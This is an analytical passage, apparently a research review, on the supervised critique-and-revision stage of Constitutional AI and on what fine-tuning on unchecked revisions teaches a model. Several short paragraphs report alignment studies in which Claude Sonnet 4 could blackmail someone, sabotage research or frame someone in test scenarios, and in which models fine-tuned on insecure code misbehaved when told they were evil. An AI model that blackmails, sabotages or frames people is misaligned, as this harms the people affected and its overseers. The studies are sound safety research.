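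For example, for a story about martial arts, the smaller critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and Qwen3-8B made most of them. The larger critic suggested reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending together. The judge rated this critique higher, but Qwen3-8B managed to carry out only isolated parts of it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a larger critic does not reliably give more useful feedback. That may be slightly too strong, since the revisions improved a little every time. Using a larger model to revise made more difference, adding 0.31 to 0.56 points with the critique held fixed.

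Yu and colleagues found a similar gap with human judges. They trained one critic on an AI model's judgements of which critiques were better, and those judgements didn't take the revisions into account. People preferred this critic's critiques to those of two other comparison critics, but the resulting revisions were about equally good. When a 70-billion-parameter model did the revising, its revisions were worse with critiques from critics trained this way than with no critique.

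The quality of a critique is a poor predictor of the quality of the revision that follows. This is somewhat reassuring about Constitutional AI, because a high rate of bad critiques doesn't imply a similar rate of bad revisions. It also means checking the critiques would be a poor way to check the training data.

### Wrong critiques did more damage when the learner could read them

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because the answers are right or wrong. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small model on a larger model's corrected solutions. The training input also included the small model's own first attempt and a critique of it. In one experiment on about 10,000 problems, the researchers kept the attempts and corrected solutions the same and changed only the critiques.

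On AMC23, a set of contest problems, the model scored 31.7% after training with relevant critiques, 26.7% with one generic sentence in their place, and 18.3% with critiques taken from other problems. It had scored 22.5% before training, so training with mismatched critiques appears to have lowered its score. The ranking was the same on two other tests, but the gaps between the generic and mismatched critiques were smaller.

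Anthropic left the critiques out of the training data, so SL-CAI never trained on text that paired a false criticism with a good answer. A bad critique could affect SL-CAI only by changing the wording of a revision.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method closer to Anthropic's. A small model rewrote its failed mathematics solutions using a larger model's critiques, then learned from the rewrites without seeing the critiques. In a separate check, an AI judge given the correct answers confirmed only 73% to 81% of the errors the larger model had flagged. The method still outperformed ordinary training with the same larger model by an average of 4.57 points across six tests.

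It is less clear how much of this came from the critiques. Normally the feedback contained both a critique and the correct answer. Removing the critique lowered the average score by 5.90 points, but feedback with only the answer is an unusually bad alternative, because a model can learn to state the answer without working it out. A fairer comparison leaves the answer out of both kinds of feedback. Critiques then led to a score of 53.72, and generic feedback led to 53.11. That gap of 0.61 points is barely larger than the roughly half a point that the researchers attributed to chance differences between training runs.

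### Why critiques mattered more for stories than for shoplifting

Kim and colleagues found a clear benefit from good critiques, while Anthropic found almost none for large models. The results are compatible, mainly because the tasks are so different. An answer that explains how to shoplift has one overwhelming fault, which the revision instruction usually specifies. A critique can add much more when the task is to revise a mediocre story, because the story has no single fault and "improve this" gives the writer little guidance.

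The critics also differed. The large gain on WritingBench came from a critic trained to help one particular model, and the untrained critic's gain over no critique was much smaller. If Anthropic had trained a critic this way, the critiques might have helped the large models too.

The scores also measure different things. A harmlessness score rises when the harm is removed, but may have little room to rise after that, especially as preference models are less reliable among good answers. A writing score can rise for many reasons, and drafts that started at 72.33 had plenty of room to improve. Anthropic also scored its revisions for helpfulness, but it compared critiqued and direct revisions on harmlessness alone. That comparison could fail to show when a critique made an answer less informative, as the fourth critique in the grocery example did.

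Model size is harder to compare. Qwen3-8B has fewer parameters than Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, but it is several years newer and may well be better at revising text. The finding that critiques help small models more is therefore not a rule about any particular number of parameters.

### Why Anthropic kept the critiques

If direct revisions from large models scored about as well, skipping the critiques would have saved a great deal of generated text. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they "may provide more transparency into the model's reasoning process". The researchers also thought this sort of reasoning might help models uncover subtler harms or unintended consequences.

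It is reasonable to hope that critiques help with subtle harms, but the comparison did not test this. The red-team prompts mostly drew out obvious harms, and the scores came from a preference model that could easily miss less obvious ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results somewhat support the idea, since accurate feedback helped even a strong model fix errors it would otherwise have missed. But that feedback came from a model that already had the error's location.

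The case for transparency is weaker. Critiques show what the model wrote before it revised, which helps people spot strange behaviour, and reading them is how the researchers learned that they were unreliable. But a critique explains a revision only if the revision depended on it, and the large models' revisions scored similarly without critiques. In the grocery example, someone who read only the third critique would wrongly conclude that the previous answer didn't mention that theft is illegal.

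## Was the model trained on the revisions better?

Crowdworkers judged SL-CAI, the model trained on the revisions, less harmful than the helpful-only model that had written them, but also less helpful. This is better evidence than the revisions' rising preference model scores, because people did the judging and they judged answers to new requests. But Bai and colleagues report no model trained with the same recipe on the unrevised answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from revising.

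### How people compared the models

The crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and picked an answer at each turn. They made up their own messages, so SL-CAI couldn't do well by memorising its training prompts.

In their earlier paper, Bai and colleagues write that the worker chose the answer "with which to proceed", so that answer became part of the conversation both models saw next. If a worker picked SL-CAI's refusal, the helpful-only model would write its next answer just after a refusal, which might make it more careful and so make the two models look more alike than they were.

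Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 snapshots (copies of a model saved during training), most of which came from the reinforcement learning experiments. Each comparison involves two snapshots, so the average snapshot took part in about 680 harmlessness comparisons. If those were all independent and the models were evenly matched, the margin of error would be roughly 26 Elo points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because a typical conversation contributed about four comparisons, all from the same person on the same subject. The paper plots the Elo scores with error bars but doesn't list their values, so the order of the models is clearer than the distances between them.

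### SL-CAI was less harmful than the model it learned from

| SL-CAI compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The helpful-only model | Better | Worse |
| The HH model | Worse | Worse |
| The pretrained model | Better | Better |

The comparison with the helpful-only model matters most, because that model wrote all of SL-CAI's training answers. SL-CAI could easily have turned out just as harmful if the revisions had kept too much of the original harm, or if the 270,592 ordinary helpful answers had trained it to go along with any request. Neither problem was bad enough to stop SL-CAI from being less harmful than the helpful-only model.

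But SL-CAI was also less helpful, which can by itself make a model less harmful. Bai and colleagues point out that helpfulness tends to increase harmfulness because a helpful model is willing to obey dangerous requests. A model that is worse at following instructions will also be worse at explaining how to make a weapon. Some of SL-CAI's advantage in harmlessness could therefore come from lost ability rather than better judgement.

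The pretrained model provides some evidence against this being the whole story. It was less helpful than SL-CAI and *more* harmful, so being unhelpful was clearly not enough to make a model safe. (The evidence is limited, because a pretrained model can be harmful in ways that have little to do with obeying requests, such as answering abuse with more abuse.)

The pretrained model is also the closest thing to SL-CAI before fine-tuning, since SL-CAI began as a pretrained model. But fine-tuning changed several things at once. It taught the network to behave like an assistant, answer ordinary questions well, and object to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues say they expected SL-CAI to score higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and any other result would have been strange.

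SL-CAI performed worse than the HH model, which was trained on human labels of harm. This comparison doesn't show whether the revisions helped, because SL-CAI could have improved a great deal from them and still done worse than the HH model.

### A new rule about evasive answers moved the baselines

The choices used to train the HH model probably rewarded evasion, whereas workers in these tests were given a new instruction to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless.

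The effect on Elo scores can be large even if neither model changes. Suppose the HH model and the helpful-only model each answer the same 100 red-team messages. In 40 cases, only the helpful-only model's answer is harmful, so the HH model wins. In 30 cases, both answers are harmless and thoughtful, and the models win 15 each. In the last 30, both answers are harmless but the HH model's is evasive. If workers with no rule about evasion prefer the evasive answer in 20 of those, the HH model wins 75 comparisons in total and leads by 191 Elo points. If workers follow the new rule every time, it wins 55 and leads by 35 points.

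These numbers are invented, but the real gap between the two models was much smaller than in the earlier paper. Bai and colleagues suspect that the new rule lowered the HH model's score and raised the helpful-only model's. They also switched from workers hired mostly through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk to workers hired through Surge AI. They didn't test the two changes separately, so the rule is a plausible but unproven explanation.

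The rule probably favoured SL-CAI over the HH model, because SL-CAI was trained on revisions that were rarely evasive. SL-CAI still scored lower on harmlessness, and the gap would probably have been wider under the old instructions.

The rule is much less likely to explain SL-CAI's lead over the helpful-only model. The helpful-only model's usual fault was agreeing to harmful requests rather than dodging them, so evasiveness should have decided few direct comparisons between the two.

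### "Harmless" here means less harmful than another model

The paper's abstract says the full method produced "a harmless but non-evasive AI assistant". One objection is that this claims too much, since the experiments show only that the new models were less harmful than older ones. No one set a standard for "harmless" and checked whether a model met it.

The objection is right about the Elo scores. Suppose a worker picks the harmless answer when only one of two answers is harmful, and otherwise picks at random. A model that gives harmful answers 70% of the time would win 60% of comparisons against one that does so 90% of the time. A model with a rate of 10% would also win 60% of comparisons against one with a rate of 30%. Both pairs would be about 70 Elo points apart, though few people would call the 70% model harmless.

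The rest of the paper is more careful than the abstract. The introduction calls the assistant "relatively harmless", and according to the caption to the main plot of Elo scores, only differences are meaningful. Anthropic's April 2023 summary for policymakers of the work by Bai and colleagues used the phrase "more harmless models", which is clumsy but accurate. Abstracts have to be short, but "less harmful" would have fitted.

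Bai and colleagues also used one absolute measure. In earlier red-teaming work, crowdworkers had rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had got a model to say something harmful. The researchers trained a language model to predict these ratings and applied it to 256 answers from each model to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. SL-CAI appears in the results as the starting point for RL-CAI. The researchers warn that the scores may not be well calibrated, because workers differ on what deserves a 2 or a 3. Even a very low average on 64 prompts wouldn't show that a model was harmless in general.

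### What if the model had learned from the first answers instead?

The most important missing comparison is a model trained on the first answers. It would start from the same pretrained network and use the same red-team prompts, helpful answers and training settings, but with the unrevised answers in place of the revisions. If *H* stands for a model's harmlessness score and "control" for this missing model, then

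*H*(SL-CAI) − *H*(helpful-only) = [*H*(SL-CAI) − *H*(control)] + [*H*(control) − *H*(helpful-only)].

The first bracket is the effect of revising, and the second is the effect of every other difference between the two models, including the switch from reinforcement learning to imitation. Bai and colleagues measured only the sum of the two effects.

The second bracket can be surprisingly large. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) ran this control for a closely related method in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 summarised Reddit posts, and people wrote feedback on the summaries. The same model then wrote five new versions of each summary and picked the one that seemed to use the feedback best. The researchers fine-tuned a plain GPT-3 model on 5,000 of the chosen summaries. As in Constitutional AI, one model wrote the revisions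 and a different model was trained on them.

People then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. They preferred the model's summary 22.5% of the time for the model that wrote the original summaries, 27.3% for a model trained on those summaries unrevised, and 31.3% for the model trained on revisions. So 4.8 points of the 8.8-point improvement came without any revision, though the exact split is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. With only 100 training examples, the models trained on revised and unrevised summaries tied.

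I̶t would be a mistake to assume that half of SL-CAI's improvement also came from something other than revising.

The first summaries were mostly decent, but the first answers to red-team prompts were typically harmful. A model trained to imitate 182,831 of those answers would almost certainly have learned to give harmful ones too. Revision therefore probably accounts for most of SL-CAI's advantage over the helpful-only model, but the size of its contribution is a guess.

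Later work by Anthropic supports that guess. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude wrote each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. The rewrite was the last of six steps, and the researchers list no check after it. They tested the trained model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

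Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 22% of such tests. Training on the conversations without the final rewrite lowered the rate only to 19%, while including the rewrite lowered it to roughly 1%, so nearly all of the benefit here depended on rewriting. But Claude Sonnet 4 writes far better than Anthropic's 2022 models, and these tests measure whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance, not how it answers a request for harmful advice.

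Some recent work still leaves out the control, a model trained on unrevised answers. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini revise its own answers to follow 12 principles, then fine-tuned the same model on 1,664 of the revised answers. Its average score for following the principles, as judged by the larger GPT-4.1, rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. The researchers compared the fine-tuned model only with the original.

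That omission matters more than usual, because the model had the principles in its prompt when it wrote its first answers. In a separate test on other prompts, first answers written this way already scored 4.55, and revision raised them only to 4.65. Training on the first answers might have produced nearly the same improvement. Bell and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, using the revised answers as the better ones. The resulting model scored 1.70, which was barely an improvement. But they used a much lower learning rate for it, so perhaps the model didn't change enough.

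### The helpful answers could have affected harmlessness too

SL-CAI was trained on both revisions and ordinary helpful answers. A model could also be trained on revisions alone, helpful answers alone, or neither. Bai and colleagues report results for SL-CAI and for the pretrained model, which was trained on neither.

The helpful answers very likely produced most of SL-CAI's gain in helpfulness over the pretrained model, but they may have either raised or lowered its harmlessness. They came from a model willing to help with almost anything, so they may have taught SL-CAI some of that willingness. They may also have taught it a polite, sensible manner that made it less likely than a pretrained model to produce abuse. If the helpful answers made SL-CAI more harmful overall, the revisions did more good than the comparison with the pretrained model suggests, and if they made it less harmful,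 the revisions did less good.

It is equally unclear why SL-CAI was less helpful than the helpful-only model. Imitating a model's answers may work less well than the reinforcement learning that produced them. Or the revisions may have made SL-CAI too ready to object, even to reasonable requests. Training a model on the helpful answers alone would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Four models without published results

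Bai and colleagues trained a series of models, SL-CAI-1 to SL-CAI-4, on the first one, two, three or all four rounds of revisions. Comparing these models could have shown how much each round contributed, but the paper describes the series in two sentences and reports no results for it in the main text or appendices.

Comparing SL-CAI-1 with SL-CAI-4 would have been especially useful, because most of the visible improvement in the revisions came in the first round. If SL-CAI-1 had been as harmless as SL-CAI-4, the other three rounds would have been mostly unnecessary.

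The results might still have been hard to interpret. If the number of helpful answers stayed the same, revisions would rise from 40% of the training set for SL-CAI-1 to 73% for SL-CAI-4, and SL-CAI-4 would have trained on more than twice as many examples. It could have become less harmful just because its training set had more refusals, even if the later revisions were no better than the early ones. A fair test would keep the number of revisions fixed and change only the round they came from.

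### No one varied the quality of the revisions

Bai and colleagues meant the supervised stage mainly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which may be why they tested it lightly. They don't report training a model on direct revisions, on revisions that a person or program had checked, or on revisions made worse on purpose.

For direct revisions, *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* relied on the finding that large models' revisions scored about as well without critiques. That doesn't show that a model trained on direct revisions would have done about as well too, because better training text doesn't always produce a better model. In the summarisation experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, the human-written summaries were better than the model's revisions, yet the model trained on the human summaries did slightly worse, at 28.9% against 31.3% for the model trained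 on the revisions.

SL-CAI's results suggest that unchecked revisions were good enough to produce a less harmful model. Training another model on only the best half of the revisions would have shown how much was lost by not checking them. That model might have been much better than SL-CAI, or almost identical.

Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues hints that filtering alone may achieve little. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of situations much like the tests, using an AI judge to keep only those in which the model behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when they added instructions that led the model to reason more about its ethics while writing the answers, then removed those instructions before training. Both sets had passed a filter for good behaviour, so the difference came from how good the remaining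 answers were.

The easiest experiment would have been to make the revisions worse, because Bai and colleagues already had the harmful first answers. They could have replaced 5%, 20% or 50% of the revisions with those answers and trained a model on each mixture. If the model had stayed about as harmless with 20% of the revisions replaced, checking each one would hardly have been worth the effort. If replacing 5% had made the model noticeably more harmful, even a fairly low rate of failed revisions would have been a serious problem.

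## How can fine-tuning on unchecked revisions improve a model?

Fine-tuning on unchecked revisions can improve a model because the model learns to write answers about as good as the revisions are on average. Each harmful revision makes harmful answers slightly more likely, and each good one makes them slightly less likely. If the revisions are better on average than what the model would have written anyway, the model improves, even if thousands of them are bad. Bai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results, and later experiments with deliberately flawed training answers mostly support it.

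### Why the model learns the average

Fine-tuning adjusts the network to make −log *p*(*y* | *x*) as small as possible on average, where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the network gives to revision *y* after prompt *x*. Suppose the revising procedure, run many times on the same prompt, would produce each revision *y* with probability *q*(*y* | *x*). The average loss for that prompt is then

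−Σ *q*(*y* | *x*) log *p*(*y* | *x*) = *H*(*q*) + *D*(*q* ‖ *p*).

*H*(*q*) measures how varied the revisions are, and training can't change it. *D*(*q* ‖ *p*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the revisions. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when *p* = *q*. A network that fitted the data perfectly would give harmful answers exactly as often as the revising procedure did.

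The loss also keeps the network from ignoring the bad revisions. If the network gave almost no probability to an answer that occurs in the data, −log *p* for that answer would be very large.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for a model trained on the output of several experts. In the paper's idealised setting, with unlimited data, a model that draws answers according to the probabilities it has learned has an expected score equal to the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert.

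In practice, each red-team prompt came with at most four revisions, far too few to show the model the full range of possible revisions. The model has to combine what it learns from similar prompts, and users will later send requests that don't closely match any of them. The model may therefore miss the average that training pushes it towards.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 60% of the first answers are harmful, and the share falls to 15% after one revision, 12% after two, 11% after three and 10% after four. Training on the last round alone points to a model that gives harmful answers to 10% of such prompts. Training on all four rounds points to

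(15 + 12 + 11 + 10) / 4 = 12%.

If 12% of Anthropic's 731,324 revisions were harmful, the training set would contain about 88,000 harmful examples. The model trained on the full set, called the student, would still be far less harmful than the model that wrote the first answers.

Some revisions could have made the answer worse. Out of every 100 first revisions, the 15 harmful ones might include 13 that failed to fix a harmful answer and two that made a harmless answer harmful. The student would learn the same thing if all 15 had started from harmful answers, because the training data doesn't include the first answers.

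Using the earlier rounds costs two percentage points here. That might be worth paying if the extra variety helps the student handle new requests.

### The revisions have to beat the student's own answers

The revisions have to be better than what the student would have written without the training, not only better than the answers they replaced. If the pretrained model that became SL-CAI had given harmful answers to only 8% of the prompts in the example, imitating the revisions would have made it more harmful, even though revising had cut the rate from 60% to 12%. SL-CAI was less harmful than the pretrained model, which is consistent with the revisions meeting this condition, but the researchers didn't vary the starting model to test it.

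Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the condition in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by counting the bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, and fine-tuning instead on answers with two lowered it to 2.9. Fine-tuning on answers with nine raised it to 24.6. The average moved in the predicted direction every time, but in the last case it went far past nine, so the averaging argument can be badly wrong about the size of a change.

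They also tried a more realistic case, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the better answer from each of many pairs written by weaker models. Its average score on eight standard tests fell from 63.9 to 56.1. Each training answer had beaten its alternative, as a revision might beat a first answer, but the model could already write better ones. Fine-tuning it on its own answers didn't help either, with a score of 62.7. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports the same pattern for reasoning tasks, where fine-tuning on a weaker model's reasoning lowered performance and fine-tuning on reasoning from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised it. The same revisions can therefore improve one model and damage another.

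Imitation has one advantage when nobody has checked the data. Geng and colleagues also trained the small Llama model on pairs, teaching it to prefer one answer to another. When it learned to prefer three headings to two, it wrote an average of 81.1 headings, and when it learned to prefer two to three, it wrote 1.1. Training on pairs can take a model well beyond its data, in whichever direction the pairs favor. If Anthropic had paired each revision with the answer it replaced, every revision that was slightly worse than its original would have trained the student toward worse answers. Under imitation, such a revision does little damage as long as it is still a decent answer.

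### What happened when researchers added bad answers on purpose

If the averaging argument is right, a student model should get steadily worse as the share of bad training answers rises. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with competition mathematics. The researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open model, write solutions that reached the correct answer and thoroughly flawed ones with invented formulas and wrong final answers. They then fine-tuned the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on five mixtures of the two and recorded its best test accuracy during each run.

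If *f* is the flawed share, a straight line between the two pure data sets gives an accuracy of 23 − 15*f* percent.

| Flawed solutions in the training set | Straight-line prediction | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% (fixed by the data) | 23% |
| 25% | 19.3% | 18% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 14% |
| 75% | 11.8% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% (fixed by the data) | 8% |

The three mixtures all came within two points of the line. Before fine-tuning, the small model scored 12%, so training still helped when half the solutions were nonsense, made no difference at 75%, and did harm at 100%. (With four worked examples in its prompt, the untrained model scored 17%. By that stricter standard, half was already too many.)

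Correctness wasn't the only thing that mattered. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions, all of them correct, gave only 17% accuracy, slightly less than fine-tuning on the set in which 25% of the solutions were flawed. Chandra and colleagues think this is because the model-written solutions were closer to what the student would write, and so easier to learn from. Anthropic's revisions came from a model in the same family as the student, so they may have had the same advantage, but the 2022 experiments included no human-written revisions for comparison.

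The researchers also fine-tuned the small model on solutions that the larger model had got wrong without being told to. The small model's accuracy reached 19%, even though every final answer in its training set was wrong. Six of the ten solutions the researchers read had only minor problems, so the small model had plenty of correct steps to learn from. An imperfect revision can be useful in the same way. If it refuses to help with a burglary but keeps a prejudiced remark about the neighbours, the student can still learn the refusal. The worked example counts every revision as either harmful or harmless, so it probably overstates the damage from partial failures.

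The straight-line relationship in mathematics may not hold for harm, though. A student that copies harmful advice might become more willing to help with other kinds of harm too, which is a broader effect than getting a problem wrong after copying a bad formula.

### Faults that all the revisions share

Suppose that every revision in the worked example also ended with a lecture about the user's morals, and that none of the first answers did. The student would still give harmful answers to about 12% of red-team prompts, but it would lecture the user on all of them. Training on more revisions with the same ending wouldn't help, because averaging doesn't reduce a fault that every example shares.

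Errors that differ from one example to the next are easier to remove. A model can choose its most likely answer each time instead of drawing one at random from its learned probabilities, which works like a majority vote over its training examples. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by training a small model on text from 100 simulated sources, each of which got only 20% of a set of invented facts right and made independent mistakes. The model's accuracy stayed close to that of its sources when it drew answers at random, but rose above 80% when it always chose the most likely one. Abreu and colleagues warn, however, that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, and a vote can't be relied on to remove those.

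Zhang and colleagues found something similar in chess. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. When they chose moves with almost no randomness, both models played at a rating of around 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass those players. The researchers attribute the difference to how varied the games were.

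The effect of the 12% in the worked example therefore depends on how the harmful revisions are spread across prompts. If each prompt had a 12% chance of getting a harmful revision, most revisions for every prompt would be good, and a student that always chose the most likely answer might almost never be harmful. If the reviser always failed on the same 12% of prompts, perhaps because it didn't recognise some kind of fraud, the student would fail on them too. The real revisions probably contained both kinds of error. Bai and colleagues plot harmfulness with and without random sampling, with SL-CAI as a starting point, but they don't discuss the difference.

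The revisions in Anthropic's data are likely to share faults, because one kind of model wrote them all after seeing the same few worked examples. In all four examples about harm, the revision instruction includes a request to "politely point out any harmful assumptions from the human". Two of the 16 principles contain much the same request, and about 41% of prompts would have received at least one of those two over four rounds. Most of the revisions could therefore share a tendency to correct the user.

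Some of this was intentional, because the researchers wanted the model to explain its objections. They don't report how often SL-CAI lectured people. The revisions' falling helpfulness scores could reflect more lecturing, but they could also reflect plain refusals. Shared faults can be much odder than lecturing. In one later replication, a small model learned to repeat emojis.

### Learning to do something without being asked

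The averaging argument doesn't explain why the revisions were so much better than the first answers when the same model wrote both. The most likely reason is that the model could already write a sensible refusal when told to remove harmful content, but usually didn't when a user simply asked for help with a crime. The student learned to write such refusals without that instruction.

Anthropic had used a similar idea a year earlier. Askell and colleagues put 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of a model, and its answers became less toxic. They then trained a model to behave as if the conversations were there, a technique they named context distillation. If *C* is the added text and *X* is whatever follows it, training minimises

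*D*(*p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*(*X*)),

where *p*₀ is the original model and *p* is the student. For large models, this reduced toxicity about as much as the sample conversations themselves. In direct comparisons, crowdworkers preferred the model that still had the conversations in its prompt only about 53% of the time.

In the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, the added text is the first answer, the critique, the worked examples and the instructions. It changes from one example to the next, so the student learns a blend:

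*q*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*c* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *c*).

Here *c* is one possible version of the added text, *P*(*c* | *x*) is how often it occurs, and π is the reviser. The student has to reproduce the average effect of all the principles and critiques with none of them in its prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes an even closer parallel, in which a model works through a problem in a scratchpad before answering and is then trained to give the final answer without the scratchpad, much as Anthropic dropped the critique and kept the revision.

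Context distillation can work even when the added text is unchecked. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B wrote lessons from its own mathematics solutions without being told which were correct. Its accuracy was 75.0% without the lessons and 77.6% with them in its prompt. After ordinary context distillation, it scored 78.5% without the lessons in its prompt. When the researchers first picked the best set of lessons by testing them on other problems, the distilled model scored 79.5%.

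Checking therefore improved the mathematics result by only about a point. It helped much more in a simple navigation game played by a smaller model, where accuracy after distillation was 22.9% with unchecked lessons and 35.2% with the best ones. Ye and colleagues checked the text in the prompt, which is more like checking Anthropic's principles than its individual revisions, but their results suggest that the value of checking depends heavily on the task.

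In both tasks, the distilled model did at least as well as its teacher, the model with the lessons in its context. The averaging argument gives no reason to expect the distilled model to do better than its teacher, so some of the benefit may come from practice on the task itself.

Removing the instructions from the training examples was probably essential. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, with a prompt in the training examples that described the assistant as malicious and evil. When tested without that prompt, the models rarely misbehaved, but they did so readily when told "You are evil". If Anthropic's examples had still included the request to remove harmful content, SL-CAI might similarly have learned to be harmless mainly when asked.

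The distillation account is consistent with Anthropic's results, but the 2022 paper doesn't test it. A direct test would compare SL-CAI's answers with the helpful-only model's answers after that model has critiqued and revised them. This would show how much of the improvement from revision SL-CAI had kept.

### How the design affects errors

Several choices in the supervised stage probably kept errors from spreading, though Bai and colleagues didn't test this by training models without those choices. For example, the fine-tuning data left out the critiques, so a false criticism could reach the fine-tuned model only through the revision.

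Drawing principles at random made it less likely that one badly worded principle would affect every revision. If every round had used the principle about young children, the student might have learned to talk to all red-teamers as if they were young children. With 16 principles, only about one revision in 16 would come directly from that instruction, although later revisions could keep its tone. The paper's test of different numbers of principles is only weak evidence on this point, because it measured the harmlessness of the revisions, not the behaviour of a trained model.

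The ordinary helpful answers probably limited where the student used what it had learned from the revisions. A real network generalises across prompts, so without these answers it might have started objecting to harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe. The averaging argument leaves out this effect, because it assumes that the best answer to a red-team prompt depends only on the revisions for that prompt. The helpful answers were unchecked too, so the student would have learned any mistakes the helpful-only model often made, such as inventing facts, just as it would have learned to lecture from revisions that often did so.

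The most important choice may have been to use a reviser that already followed instructions well. If it had often misunderstood the request to revise, its revisions might have been no better than the first answers, and training on them would have helped the student little or not at all. Bai and colleagues tried helpful-only models of several sizes as revisers, but they did not try a model without helpfulness training.

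## How much of the final result is owed to the supervised stage?

It is unclear how much of the final result came from the supervised stage, because Bai and colleagues report no RL run without it. RL made SL-CAI significantly less harmful, so the revisions can't account for the whole result. When Anthropic left out the supervised stage in a later experiment with a larger model, harm scores still fell during RL. The revisions probably gave RL a less harmful model to start from, but they may have made little difference to the final result.

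### How SL-CAI became RL-CAI

In the RL stage, SL-CAI wrote two answers to each of the 182,831 red-team prompts. A feedback model, usually a plain pretrained model, used a principle from a new set of 16 to choose the less harmful answer. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label was the feedback model's probabilities for the two answers, rescaled to add up to 1.

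Bai and colleagues describe no check of individual labels or revisions. But they did test the labelling method on 438 comparisons for which they had already decided the right answer. The largest models came fairly close to preference models trained on human choices, and their probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. The paper reports no similar test of the revisions.

The preference model learned from these 182,831 AI labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and RL then used about 1.28 million prompts. In a second version, the helpful-only model was the feedback model and reasoned step by step before choosing (chain of thought).

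Crowdworkers judged RL-CAI significantly less harmful than SL-CAI, the helpful-only model and the HH model. The chain-of-thought version seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than standard RL-CAI. RL-CAI was also "virtually never evasive".

Absolute harm scores on 64 held-out prompts fell during RL for both versions of RL-CAI and for the HH model, and rose for the helpful-only model. The fall for RL-CAI is also good evidence that RL reduced harm beyond what the revisions had achieved. The HH model's fall is harder to interpret, because a canned refusal counts as harmless on this scale. Crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings of the HH model declined late in its training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive.

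### The missing runs

RL-CAI and the HH model had the same RL prompts and settings, but they differed in both their starting point and their labels.

| Starting model | Human labels of harm | AI labels of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | HH model | No reported run |
| SL-CAI | No reported run | RL-CAI |

RL-CAI's lead over the HH model could come from the AI labels, the revisions or both. Testing AI labels without the revisions, or human labels with them, would have helped to separate the two effects. The human labels were probably biased towards evasion, which complicates the comparison further.

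An RL run without the supervised stage would need careful interpretation. SL-CAI was the starting point for RL, and it also wrote the answers that the feedback model compared. Without the supervised stage, another model would have to write those answers, so the run would change both the starting point and the source of the answers.

The supervised stage's contribution to the final result depends on how well RL would have done without it, which the scores after each stage don't show. Suppose SL-CAI was 100 Elo points more harmless than the pretrained model, and RL added another 150, so that 40% of the total gain came before RL began. RL starting from the pretrained model might have gained all 250 points by itself, in which case skipping the supervised stage would have made no difference to the final score. Or it might have stalled at 120, and skipping the stage would have lowered the final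 score by 130 points.

### A head start for reinforcement learning

Bai and colleagues make a fairly modest claim for the supervised stage. They say its main purpose was to bring the model's answers closer to the kind they wanted, or "on-distribution", so that RL would need less exploration and training.

Exploration matters because RL can only reward answers that the model writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SL-CAI gives a thoughtful refusal to 60% of red-team prompts and another starting model does so for 2%. With the other model, only about one answer in 50 would be a thoughtful refusal that RL could reinforce, which would slow training but probably not prevent it from working. The RL stage had 673,973 red-team prompts, so one answer to each from that model would still include more than 13,000 thoughtful refusals. The supervised stage would be much more important if the starting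 model almost never wrote one. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, similarly describes fine-tuning first as essential when a model doesn't know the task or can't produce enough good answers to learn from.

The 2022 paper doesn't report how much training the supervised stage saved, but it contains one hint that a better starting model can stop mattering after RL. Anthropic's earlier human-feedback models went through context distillation before RL, while the new ones started directly from pretrained models. Bai and colleagues write that they hadn't seen much benefit from context distillation because RL improved the models so much more. But those runs used human labels, and context distillation with a few polite conversations is a much milder intervention than training on hundreds of thousands of revisions.

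### Anthropic later skipped the supervised stage

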